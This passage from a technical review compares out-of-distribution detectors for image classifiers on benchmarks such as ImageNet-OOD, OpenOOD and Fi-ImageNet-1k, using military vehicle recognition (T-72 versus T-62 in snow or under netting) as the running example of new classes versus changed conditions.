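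Fang and colleagues show that when the number of possible familiar distributions is finite, detection is learnable if and only if a single rule can be nearly optimal both for the familiar data and for every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany them. They conclude that detection is learnable for images with clearly different labels and styles, but that no one should expect a "universally working" algorithm. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) presents outlier exposure as a way to weaken the conditions that this line of theory requires, because the sample outliers supply some of the missing information.

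None of these guarantees covers a detector that should reject a T-62 and accept a T-72 in snow. Fang and colleagues define familiar inputs as those from the training distribution and unfamiliar inputs as those with new labels, so a T-72 in snow is neither. Garov and Chaudhuri ignore class labels and count anything from outside the training distribution as unfamiliar, so their ideal detector may be correct, by their definition, to reject the T-72. A guarantee for ATR would need a further assumption about which differences between images come from conditions and which come from the type of vehicle.

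## Experiments on photographs that hold one kind of change fixed

Without such an assumption, researchers must vary one change and hold the other as steady as possible to learn which one a detector responds to. Most start from ImageNet-1K, because several companion sets keep its classes and change the conditions. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise, simulated weather and digital damage to the original photographs. ImageNet-R shows 200 of the classes as cartoons, embroidery, toys, tattoos and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch shows all 1,000 as sketches.

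In these tests, most detectors respond to changed conditions at least as strongly as to new classes, and many newer detectors do so more than the maximum softmax probability method from 2016. Whether that counts as success depends on how the detectors are scored. *COOkeD* (2025) treats shifted images of known classes as familiar, because the classifier should be able to label them, and so penalizes detectors for rejecting them. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as unfamiliar and rewards detectors for rejecting them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does the same with other shifts, arguing that they can make a network unreliable.

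### ImageNet-OOD: new classes with little else changed

ImageNet-1K, which supplies the known classes, is part of the larger ImageNet-21K, whose creators gathered all the photographs in the same way. Photographs from the remaining classes should therefore differ from the known ones in class and little else. However, some of the remaining classes overlap with known classes or look very similar to them. "Frozen dessert" includes ice cream, which is a known class, and most people can't tell a viola from a violin. Yang and colleagues removed all broader and narrower terms for the known classes. They also removed all living things, because the label hierarchy mixes biological and everyday names. They then spent 20 hours picking classes that a person could tell apart from the known ones, and six more hours removing mislabelled images. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images from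 637 classes. It deliberately leaves out the closest look-alikes, so it tests new classes that a careful observer would recognise as new.

Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. Four of the detectors need a brief introduction:

- Max-Cosine compares the direction of an image's features with the direction for each class and ignores their size.
- ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie outside the main directions of the training data.
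- ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing a score.
- ASH removes most of the feature values and simplifies the rest. ASH-B is one version of it.

The first three columns of the table give AUROC. In the third, renditions of known classes count as familiar. The last column gives the share of correctly classified renditions rejected by a threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD.

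| Detector | Known photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Known photographs against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-R renditions against ImageNet-OOD | Correctly classified renditions rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8% | 84.6% | 48.0% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 87.6% | 38.9% | 61.2% |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7% | 85.8% | 36.3% | not given |
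| ViM | 79.8% | 88.9% | 35.9% | 68.8% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 90.1% | 46.2% | not given |
| ReAct | 63.4% | 82.7% | 35.0% | 68.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 76.0% | 37.8% | 80.2% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 76.0% | 36.9% | 83.1% |

OpenImage-O also contains new classes, but its photographs come from a different source. There, ASH-B beats the softmax score by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD both leads disappear, and the best detector, Max-Cosine, beats the softmax score by less than one point. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which the detectors disagreed most. ViM tended to reject images that look like textures, and ASH-B tended to reject images that contain text. OpenImage-O seems to have more images in these unusual styles, so part of the newer detectors' advantage came from covariate shift.

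All nine detectors scored below 50% in the third column, so they usually ranked a cartoon or toy version of a known object as less familiar than an ordinary photograph of a new one. The softmax score came closest to chance. The pattern was the same on ImageNet-Sketch, with 46% for the softmax score and 26% for k-nearest neighbours.

The last column is the most relevant to a working recogniser, because it counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly. On ordinary photographs, the 75% threshold rejected 18% of these images with the softmax score and 22% with ViM. On ImageNet-C, it rejected 54% and 85%. In fog, a vehicle recogniser that behaved like this would pass most of its correctly recognised targets to the analyst.

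### Is it the kind of change or the size?

A cartoon differs from a photograph more than one photograph differs from another, so the detectors might be responding only to the size of the change. Yang and colleagues checked this by measuring how far each image lay from its nearest ImageNet-1K photograph, using features from a separate network trained without labels on another photo collection. They sorted ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance, computed each group's AUROC against ordinary photographs of known classes, and fitted a line of AUROC against distance for each dataset.

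Images at greater measured distances were easier to detect in both datasets. But at similar distances, ViM, energy and ReAct detected the renditions in ImageNet-R better than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. For energy, the 95% interval for the line's intercept was 0.850 to 0.874 on ImageNet-R and 0.755 to 0.779 on ImageNet-OOD. For the softmax score, the two intervals overlapped. The size of the change alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although the comparison depends on the distance measure, which might underestimate changes of style.

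A single photograph of an ostrich shows the effect on a smaller scale. The classifier labelled it correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and the detectors ranked it as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. Yang and colleagues then zoomed in on the bird. The label stayed the same, confidence fell only to 98%, and the softmax score still ranked the picture above 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Its rank fell by 38.4% with ViM and by 39.6% with ReAct, leaving it above only about 60% of them. One picture is weak evidence, but in ATR it is routine for a vehicle to fill more of the frame.

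The same team also tried the detectors on five networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so no image should be more familiar to them than any other, and a sound detector should score 50%. The detectors did score 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they confidently flagged blurred images as unfamiliar and rated noisy images as more familiar than clean ones. A detector can therefore respond to some conditions even when the network is untrained. This bias can't explain all the results above, because the untrained networks tended to rate ImageNet-R as familiar, the opposite of what the trained ones did.

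### How a detector can gain by trusting mistakes

The maximum logit beats the softmax score by 0.7 points on ImageNet-OOD, but even that small gain does not come from recognising new classes better. Yang and colleagues split the familiar images into those the classifier labels correctly and those it gets wrong. If a is the classifier's accuracy, then

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(wrong)

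where each term on the right compares one group of familiar images with the new classes.

| Comparison | Softmax | Maximum logit | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly labelled against new classes | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Wrongly labelled against new classes | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Correctly against wrongly labelled | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

If the accuracy is 77%, switching from the softmax score to the maximum logit loses about 0.5 points (0.77 × 0.6) on the correctly labelled images and gains about 1.6 points (0.23 × 7.1) on the wrongly labelled ones. The total rises even though the detector gets slightly worse at telling correctly labelled images from new classes.

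In ATR, the usual definition counts a detector as correct when it accepts a T-72 that the classifier has called a BMP-2, because the T-72 is in the library. The user then gets a wrong label with no warning. When Yang and colleagues instead scored the detectors on flagging every error, the softmax score did better than the maximum logit, 86.9% to 84.1%.

### Separate scores for new classes and changed conditions

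*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, by Wang, Vaze and Han, reaches a similar result, though it views the newer scores more favourably. Open-set recognition is a parallel field that also tries to detect unseen classes, usually classes of a dataset that were withheld from training. The study ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test and found that methods that did well on one usually did well on the other.

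Outlier exposure was clearly the best training method on small images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the maximum logit as the score, it raised the average AUROC from 94.4% to 98.6% on images from other datasets, and from 90.3% to 93.6% on withheld classes. The team then used larger images and scored the two kinds of change separately. The new classes came from collections of general objects, birds, cars and aircraft, and the changed conditions came from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Here a higher AUROC on changed conditions means the detector flags more of them.

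| Training, with the maximum logit as the score | New classes | Changed conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| Outlier exposure with photographs of places | 80.8% | 71.2% |
| Outlier exposure with 15 million varied web photographs | 71.1% | 73.1% |

Outlier exposure lost its advantage on both. Its success depends on how closely the sample outliers resemble the test images. The nearest neighbours of a test outlier were usually among the sample outliers in the small tests but often weren't in the large ones, and adding millions of varied photographs didn't close the gap. This suggests that a large general collection is unlikely to cover all possible confusers. Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure made the classifier less accurate under changed conditions, so the lower figure for those conditions doesn't mean that the classifier copes with them.

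Wang and colleagues recommend the maximum logit and energy scores as the most reliable choice at both scales. With ordinary training, softmax, maximum logit and energy all averaged 80.7% on new classes. On changed conditions they averaged 75.5%, 77.9% and 78.1% respectively, and on ImageNet-R alone 80.5%, 86.7% and 87.0%. The whole gain over softmax therefore came from flagging known classes under changed conditions, much as Yang and colleagues found. That is useful to an engineer who wants a warning about any change, but unwelcome if the system is meant to recognise T-72s in snow.

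The same study includes images of known bird species pasted onto other backgrounds, the closest photographic equivalent to a vehicle on new terrain. The softmax and maximum logit scores flagged these images about equally well, with AUROCs near 82% on an easier split and 75% on a harder one. Traces of the pasting may have made the images easier to flag.

Differences between the network's layers may partly explain the two responses. In a classifier trained on four CIFAR-10 classes, images of the withheld classes produced nearly the same activity as familiar images in the early layers, and the activity differed only in later layers. Photographs of house numbers, which have very different textures and colours, produced activity that differed strongly from that of familiar images in the early layers and less in the later ones. A detector's response may therefore depend partly on which layer it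 uses.

### Full-spectrum tests

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 methods and then repeated the ImageNet tests in what they call the full-spectrum setting. This setting keeps the same new classes but adds shifted images of the known classes, which still count as familiar. The added images come from ImageNet-R, a sample of ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs of the known classes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* measured a small shift for ImageNet-V2 and large shifts for the other two.

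For most detectors, AUROC on near novelty fell by more than ten points. The softmax score's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near novelty and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far novelty. These averages understate the problem because nearly half of the familiar images were still ordinary photographs. If the near-novelty AUROC for those stayed at 76.0%, it must have been about 47% for the shifted images to bring the average down to 60.8%. That is slightly worse than chance and very close to the 48.0% that Yang and colleagues measured with ImageNet-R and other new classes.

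Some of those rejections were reasonable, because the classifier had mislabelled the images. Its accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% when the shifted images were added to the test, which implies that it labelled only about 35% of them correctly. The full-spectrum score still penalises a detector for rejecting the mislabelled ones. However, the figures from Yang and colleagues for correctly labelled images show that the detectors also reject many shifted images that the classifier gets right.

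Zhang and colleagues' results also qualify the case for the softmax score. GradNorm measures how much the last layer's weights would change if the network were pushed towards equal probabilities for all classes. SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class. In the full-spectrum setting, both were only slightly ahead of the softmax score on near novelty, but they reached about 83% on far novelty, 11 points above the softmax score. Part of this lead may come from differences in appearance rather than class, because, as *COOkeD* notes, far-novelty test sets usually differ from the training images in both. In a later full-spectrum comparison, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that a version of ASH was the best of the methods that modify a network's features before scoring.

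MOS, which sorts classes into broad groups before choosing among them, had the smallest fall. Its AUROC on near novelty dropped from 72.9% to 66.2%, starting below the softmax score and finishing above it. Training on altered images also helped on near novelty but brought no clear benefit on far novelty. AugMix, which trains the network on blends of several altered copies of each photograph, raised SHE from 61.2% to 69.7% on near novelty, the best result in the full-spectrum tests, but raised the softmax score only to 63.1%.

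In all these tests, the known classes appear in changed conditions while the new ones appear in ordinary conditions. In the field, fog covers both known and new vehicles. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applies the same changes to known and new classes, so a difference in conditions between them can't mislead a detector. Existing detectors still got worse, and those that rely on the training distribution fell to an AUROC of around 50%. Changed conditions can therefore make known objects look new, and can also make it harder to tell new objects from known ones when both appear in the same conditions.

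### Overhead images and a change of sensor

*OpenEarthSensing* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) brought this kind of test closer to ATR. The researchers collected 157,674 overhead images in 189 classes from five sources: two sets of colour satellite images and one set each of colour aerial, multispectral and infrared images. They trained classifiers on 94 classes from one of the satellite sets and used the other 95 as new classes, 48 of them clearly different from the known classes and 47 more similar. To test changed conditions, they took images of both known and new classes from the other four sources.

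Average performance fell by about 20–30% when the images came from the same type of sensor but with different angles, heights, resolutions or times, and by about 30–40% when the type of sensor changed. Xiang and colleagues conclude that detectors often mistake known classes for new ones under such changes. The images of new classes also changed sensor, so some of the loss probably also comes from new and known classes becoming harder to tell apart.

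The softmax and maximum logit scores did well in nearly every domain, and the softmax score beat most methods that need special training. No single way of altering the training images helped in every domain. One helped with infrared images, and another helped with changes of angle and resolution. Models pretrained on both images and text also performed worse under the changes, but those whose image network was trained further did better than the others.

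This is the best evidence here on a change of sensor, but only 37 of the 189 classes are objects. The other 152 are scenes, such as types of land use. The dataset has no radar images.

### What photographs can't show about radar and infrared

A tank is still recognizable in a sketch, so it is fair to ask a classifier to label it. A tank is not always recognizable in a radar image taken from a new angle, and no photographic test reproduces this problem. The blur and noise in ImageNet-C are also poor substitutes for radar speckle, shadows and overlapping echoes. Infrared images depend on heat, so a vehicle can look different after its engine has run or the ground has cooled, even if nothing visible has changed.

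The ranking of detectors also changes with the size of the library. Zhang and colleagues found that k-nearest neighbours beat the softmax score on near novelty with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, by 90.6% to 88.0%, but lost with the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, by 71.1% to 76.0%. A radar library of ten vehicle types has as few classes as CIFAR-10, but its classes are much more alike. The detectors that did best on ImageNet may therefore not be the best for radar.

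The table below shows how each family of detectors responds to the two kinds of change in photographs. It omits ensembles and density models, which these comparisons mostly left out.

| Detector family | New classes | Known classes under changed conditions | Where studies disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | Moderate detection, about 80% on ImageNet-OOD | Flags many, but usually fewer than other detectors | Least affected by changed conditions in Yang and colleagues; behind GradNorm and SHE on full-spectrum far novelty in Zhang and colleagues |
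| Maximum logit and energy | About the same as softmax when little else changes | Flags more than softmax | Wang and colleagues recommend them; Yang and colleagues find no practical gain |
| Feature distance (Mahalanobis, k-nearest neighbours) | Weak on ImageNet | Flags the most correctly labelled images | k-nearest neighbours leads softmax on CIFAR-10 and trails it on ImageNet |
| ViM | About the same as softmax on ImageNet-OOD | Flags many more than softmax | Clear lead on OpenImage-O, none on ImageNet-OOD |
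| ReAct | Depends on the network | Flags many more than softmax | Far behind softmax across 13 networks in Yang and colleagues; slightly ahead on near novelty with one network in Zhang and colleagues |
| ASH | About the same as softmax on ImageNet-OOD | Flags slightly more than softmax | A version of it leads a later full-spectrum comparison |
| GradNorm and SHE | Behind softmax on near novelty, ahead on far | Lose less than softmax in full-spectrum tests | The lead on far novelty may partly reflect differences in appearance |
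| Outlier exposure | Strong when the sample outliers resemble the real ones | Flags somewhat fewer than ordinary training at large scale, but may misclassify more | Behind ordinary training at large scale in Wang and colleagues; slightly ahead on near novelty with 200 ImageNet classes in Zhang and colleagues |

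## Experiments on unseen classes that closely resemble known ones

ImageNet-OOD leaves out the closest look-alikes, but these confusers matter most in the field, and nearly all detectors do worse on them. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) ran 18 detectors on networks trained on ImageNet-1K. One of the strongest was a version of the Mahalanobis score that first scales all feature vectors to the same length. On one network, its FPR@95 was 25% for clearly different classes and 66% for similar ones.

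### Why a similar class looks familiar

Shin and Kim trace the gap to the features each kind of object activates. A civilian truck activates few of the features typical of the class the network assigns it to, while a tank that resembles a known class activates them about as strongly as a real member of that class.

Suppose a network distinguishes T-72s from wheeled BTR-70s by two features, one for tracks and one for a large round turret. The average T-72 scores 5 on tracks and 4 on the turret, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the T-72 logit is the sum of the two scores. A T-62, which is not one of the network's classes, scores 5 and 3.5, so its T-72 logit is 8.5 instead of 9. If the BTR-70 logit is 2 in both cases, the top probability is 99.8% for the T-62 and 99.9% for the average T-72. The squared distance from the T-62 to the average T-72 is only 0.25. If the features are normally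 distributed and independent, 88% of T-72s are farther than that from the T-72 average.

Confidence and distance therefore both look normal. The T-62 has five road wheels on each side and the T-72 has six, but this network has no feature that counts them. Similarly, the small network of Li and colleagues had no feature that distinguished dogs from cats.

### Similarity as a matter of degree

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that separating known classes from new ones poses a sorites paradox, like deciding how many grains can be removed from a heap before it stops being a heap. For a network trained on "African elephant", an "African bush elephant" counts as a new class because of its label. A picture labelled "athlete" also counts as new, even if the athlete wears a T-shirt, which is a known class. Long and colleagues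 therefore measure how far each image is from the known classes instead of classifying it as known or new.

Their Incremental Shift benchmark uses CLIP, a network that gives matching pictures and captions similar features. The team wrote captions that varied the object and the style separately, and used them to learn a rotation of the features that puts object information in one half and style information in the other. To check the split, they classified ImageNet-1K photographs and got 67% accuracy with the object half, 7% with the style half and 70% with the full features. They then measured how far each of 11.6 million ImageNet-21K photographs was from its near neighbours in ImageNet-1K, separately in each half, and used these distances to sort the photographs into eight grades of semantic change and eight of covariate change.

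Because ImageNet-21K images vary little in style, the team also generated images in 51 styles, such as stained glass and paper cut-outs. The table shows the average change in a detector's AUROC, in points, with each step up in grade. All detectors used a ResNet-50 network.

| Detector | Semantic change, photographs | Covariate change, photographs | Semantic change, generated images | Covariate change, generated images |
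| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| k-nearest neighbours | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| ASH | +5.6 | −1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

From the lowest grade to the highest, a span of seven steps, the softmax score gains about 39 points on photographs. "Near" and "far" are therefore two ends of a wide range, and a detector's published AUROC depends heavily on where the test set falls within it. Some failures at the lowest grades are reasonable, since few users would want a system to reject a bush elephant labelled "African elephant".

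Every graded image counts as unfamiliar, so the covariate columns need careful reading. Moderate changes in conditions made new classes slightly harder to detect in photographs, but drastic changes of style in the generated images made them easier for most of these detectors to detect. The Mahalanobis score improved slightly more with a step in style than with a step in class. A detector could achieve that gain by reacting to snow on a T-62, but it would then also reject a T-72 in snow.

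Long and colleagues use CLIP to measure both semantic and covariate change, and they acknowledge that its picture and caption features don't match perfectly. The two kinds of change also tend to occur together. The group with the smallest change in both has 472,201 photographs, but the group with the largest semantic change and the smallest covariate change has only 898.

### New classes hidden inside ImageNet

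Benchmarks of near novelty usually take their new classes from another collection, and the resulting differences in style can help a detector. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found new classes among the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet-1K validation set, because the people who built the set had mislabelled some of them. One photograph labelled "weasel" shows a tayra, a related South American animal that is not among the 1,000 classes. Others show a diesel locomotive labelled as electric and a concert tuba labelled as a French horn.

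The team started with 2,597 photographs that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class. Two trained annotators judged each one independently, using reverse image search, a description from a language model and pictures of the most similar known classes. A third joined them for disputed cases. They agreed that 655 photographs showed 522 identifiable things outside the label set and that 962 contained a known class. They could not settle the remaining 980. The sorites problem therefore arises in practice, even for experts with time and reference material.

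Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight supervised classifiers with 21 detectors each. The table gives the lowest FPR@95 among the 21 detectors for each of four classifiers. NINCO is an earlier dataset of new classes, and its creators checked every image for objects from known classes.

| Classifier | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
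| ConvNeXt-B | 26.3% | 35.5% | 69.2% |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |

The best supervised result, 64.4%, came from combining DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters, with a relative Mahalanobis score. This score is an image's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to the training data as a whole. None of 22 further classifiers did better. With only 655 images, the margin of error is just under four points, which is far too small to explain the gap to NINCO.

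Replacing ResNet-50 with the better network EVA02-L reduced the share of wrongly accepted images by 42 percentage points on NINCO, but by only 15 on the harder Fi-ImageNet-1k. The choice of detector mattered even less. With EVA02-L, the softmax score accepted 70.5% of the new images, only 5.5 points more than the best of the other 20 methods.

Fi-ImageNet-1k is close to a worst case, because it consists of images that had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet. Not all of them are near novelty. The annotators marked 358 as close siblings of the original class, while others are looser associations, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool". Rozumnyi and colleagues note that a shared origin does not remove every difference in conditions. But it removes many of the clues that helped detectors on OpenImage-O, and without those clues detectors accept most of the new images as familiar.

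### Giving the look-alikes names

The lowest FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 51.2%. It came from SigLIP2-g, a model that compares images with text and had no special training on ImageNet. Its detector, NegLabel, compares an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of names outside them:

s(x) = Σ_known a(x, t) / (Σ_known a(x, t) + Σ_outside a(x, t))

where a(x, t) = exp(similarity of image x and name t / 0.01). Dividing by 0.01 makes small differences count. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "weasel" and 0.31 to "tayra", and matches nothing else, its score is 1/(1 + e), or 27%. Without "tayra" on the list, the score would be 100%.

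The result therefore depends on which outside names are listed. Without any, SigLIP2-g accepted 71.8% of the new images. Names from WordNet, a large database of English words, lowered this only to 68.9%, because the standard procedure picks the names least like the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues then asked a language model for 20 easily confused neighbours of every known class, about 19,600 names in all. These lowered the figure to 51.3%, and adding the WordNet names brought it to 51.2%.

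When the team supplied the 522 correct names, the figure fell to 6.0%. No real detector could have that list, but the result shows that the model's features separate most of these images from the known classes. The detector had lacked the right names to compare them with, and writing more names did not solve this. Averaged over eight models, the figure stayed near 59% with 20 to 40 neighbours per class and rose to 61% with all the neighbours from ten rounds of requests, about 74 per class.

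The list of plausible look-alikes is shorter for military vehicles than for all the classes in ImageNet, and analysts know much of it. The method would still need a model that has learned what each named vehicle looks like in the sensor's images.

### What a 64% acceptance rate means in use

Suppose a system receives 1,000 images of familiar objects and 100 of similar unseen ones. With its threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, it accepts 950 and rejects 50. At an FPR@95 of 64%, it also accepts 64 of the unseen-object images and rejects 36. Those 64 make up 6.3% of the 1,014 accepted images, and every label available to the system is wrong for them. With no detector, the system would accept all 1,100 images, and 9.1% of them would show unseen objects.

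| Situation | Unseen objects accepted | Share of accepted images that are unseen objects | Images sent to the analyst | Share of those that are unseen objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No detector | 100 | 9.1% | 0 | – |
| FPR@95 of 64%, best supervised result on Fi-ImageNet-1k | 64 | 6.3% | 86 | 42% |
| FPR@95 of 51%, with names of look-alikes | 51 | 5.1% | 99 | 49% |
| FPR@95 of 17%, EVA02-L on NINCO | 17 | 1.8% | 133 | 62% |

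These shares leave out familiar objects that the classifier mislabels. If it mislabels 10% of the 950 familiar images it accepts, that adds 95 wrong labels, for a total of 159 out of 1,014, or 16%. The share also depends on how common the look-alikes are. If they were as common as the familiar objects, the system would accept 640 of 1,000 look-alikes, and 40% of the accepted images would show unseen objects.

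### How a benchmark can manufacture failure

A detector can score poorly on a new class that is not hard to detect. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector that measures how a network's features move when parts of the network are switched off. On a set of scanned documents with memos as the unseen class, its AUROC was 0.326, well below chance, so the detector was systematically ranking memos as more familiar than documents from the known classes.

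The detector correctly scored memos as familiar, because they were in both the network's training data and the detector's reference examples of familiar classes. When Balachandran removed them from both and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC on memos rose to 0.911, and that of the ordinary Mahalanobis score rose from 0.555 to 0.937. Testers can easily make the same mistake of leaving a supposedly unseen class in the data when they pick a difficult one from an existing library, as with held-out military vehicles.

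Balachandran proposes a check that needs no retraining. A simple linear classifier is trained with labels to separate the suspect class from the others. If it succeeds almost perfectly while the ordinary detectors stay below an AUROC of 0.65, the class may have leaked into the reference data that defines what counts as familiar. In controlled tests, this rule caught 18 of 20 planted leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean settings. It also flagged one of 24 standard pairs of image datasets, a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. That pair has no leak, but the broad classes of CIFAR-10 overlap with the narrower ones the network was trained on. A more reliable check is to remove the suspect class from the detector's reference data and see whether the score recovers.

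Detectors also perform poorly on unseen classes that closely resemble known ones when the test is clean. Balachandran removed posts about Macintosh hardware from a collection of newsgroup posts before training. The detectors scored only 0.51 to 0.60 on the removed posts, while the linear classifier, which had labelled examples of both kinds, scored 0.88.

Known objects in the test images cause a different error, because a detector loses points for correctly accepting them. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 popular test sets with small samples from which the makers of NINCO had removed such images. With EVA02-L and the best detector for each set, the average FPR@95 was 22.6% on the full sets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. On one set of animal and plant species, it fell from 40% to 15%.

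Fi-ImageNet-1k avoids this problem because its annotators looked for known objects anywhere in the picture. It may still have a mild form of the leak, since ImageNet's training photographs probably contain similar labelling mistakes and a classifier may have learned from a few tayras labelled "weasel". The 655 images make up 1.3% of the validation set. If mistakes are about as rare in the training data, they are unlikely to explain most of a 64% acceptance rate.

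### Attempts at repair

Shin and Kim look for small deviations inside the features of the predicted class. Their method, PLUS, first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each feature vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. For each class c, it keeps the 16 directions that the training images of that class use most. If u is the image's position along these directions, the signal is

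z(x) = (u − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (u − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average position of the class and Σ_c describes how that class alone varies. PLUS puts z and the score of an existing detector on the same scale, with high values meaning "unfamiliar", and adds half of z to the score.

The usual Mahalanobis score uses one Σ for all classes. In the tank example, suppose instead that the turret feature's standard deviation is 1 across all classes but only 0.1 among T-72s. The T-62's shortfall of 0.5 is then five T-72 standard deviations, and z is 25. Tests with parts of the method removed support this explanation. The gain on near novelty disappeared with 16 random directions, and it almost disappeared on ResNet-50 when all classes shared one Σ.

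PLUS raised AUROC on near novelty for all 18 detectors on all seven networks, but the largest gains went to detectors that had been close to or below chance. The strong Mahalanobis version mentioned above gained between 1.2 and 3.5 points on the three main networks. The lowest FPR@95 on near novelty for any detector on those networks fell from 63.3% to 60.8%. On far novelty, some of the best detectors lost up to about one point. The near-novelty images came from NINCO and another ImageNet benchmark, so the method's effect on Fi-ImageNet-1k is unknown.

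Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, change the training instead. Label smoothing replaces a training label of 100% for the true class with a slightly lower figure and spreads the rest over all classes. In the methods they study, this weakens the pull of each image towards its own class. They vary the amount ε from image to image:

ε_i = 2ε · sigmoid(−|α| u_i)

where u_i is the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the true class, and α sets how strongly the amount varies. With ε = 0.2 and α = 3, an image with 90% on the true class and 5% on its nearest rival gets a smoothing of 0.37. An image that favours the wrong class by 50 points gets 0.07, so training pulls it harder towards the right class. The aim is to make the known classes compact and leave more empty space between them for new ones.

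The test data cover bird species, car models and aircraft variants, which are among the closest photographic counterparts to vehicle recognition. About half of the classes in each set were withheld. The gains of up to 4.7% reported in the abstract are relative and come from a measure that combines rejection with correct classification. The largest relative gain in AUROC was 3.5%, from 67.1% to 69.4%. With the strongest of the four training methods, relative changes in AUROC on the most similar unseen classes ranged from −0.15% to +1.57%. The best AUROC on those classes was about 73% for birds, 78% for aircraft and 82% for cars.

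Neither team tested known classes under changed conditions. PLUS could make false rejections more common under those conditions, because it magnifies small deviations in features that barely vary within a class's training images. If all the T-72s in the training images have bare turrets, a T-72 with camouflage netting on its turret could produce as large a z as a different type of tank.

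## Detectors designed to reject new classes and tolerate changed conditions

A detector that should accept a T-72 under netting needs a way to distinguish the effects of conditions from those of class, but most detectors have none. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) observes that many open-set methods label every out-of-distribution sample as unknown, which limits their use when conditions change. Four methods try to separate these effects by using extra information: the style of the image, the other images in a stream, a set of unlabelled images from deployment, or a generative model's reconstructions of the image.

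### Subtracting the style of an image

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced the full-spectrum goal, under which known classes in changed conditions still count as familiar. Their score, SEM, assumes that an image's features x combine a semantic part x_s, which reflects the class, and a style part x_n, and that the two are independent. Then p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n), and dividing by the style part leaves only the semantic part:

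SEM(x) = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

The method estimates p(x) from the network's final features. For p(x_n), it uses the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first convolutional layer, which mostly reflect brightness, contrast and texture. It models each density with a Gaussian mixture, which combines several bell-shaped clusters. The method also fine-tunes the network on artificially blended images so that these style features cluster more tightly for ordinary training images.

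In the example below, snow lowers both log-densities by 10, so it cancels out.

| Object | log p(x) | log p(x_n) | SEM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-72 on grass | −10 | −2 | −8 |
| T-72 in snow | −20 | −12 | −8 |
| T-62 on grass | −14 | −2 | −12 |

SEM correctly ranks the T-72 in snow as more familiar than the T-62, whereas density alone would reverse them. The effect of snow cancels only if it changes both terms equally. If the classifier has learned to ignore snow, the T-62 in snow still has a log p(x) of −14, and subtracting −12 gives −2. SEM then ranks the T-62 in snow, an unlisted tank, as more familiar than an ordinary T-72 on grass.

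In one test, the network was trained on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and house numbers and postal digits also counted as familiar. The new images included notMNIST, a set of letters similar in style to the MNIST digits. SEM separated the letters from all the digits with an AUROC of 97%, compared with 79% for the Mahalanobis score, 33% for the softmax score and 25% for the energy score.

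However, little of the gain on near novelty came from subtracting style. Across the two near-novelty sets for digits, log p(x) alone reached an AUROC of 87.3%, and the full score reached 88.5%. Subtracting style helped more on far novelty, raising the AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%.

SEM also did badly when the familiar digits were all ordinary MNIST images. At the usual threshold it accepted 91% of texture photographs, while the energy score accepted 0.2%. The style term alone accepted almost none of them and beat every earlier detector in the comparison on this classic test. A detector can therefore do almost perfectly on this test without recognising digits. SEM discards the style information that makes the test easy, and may be more likely to accept an image because its style is unusual.

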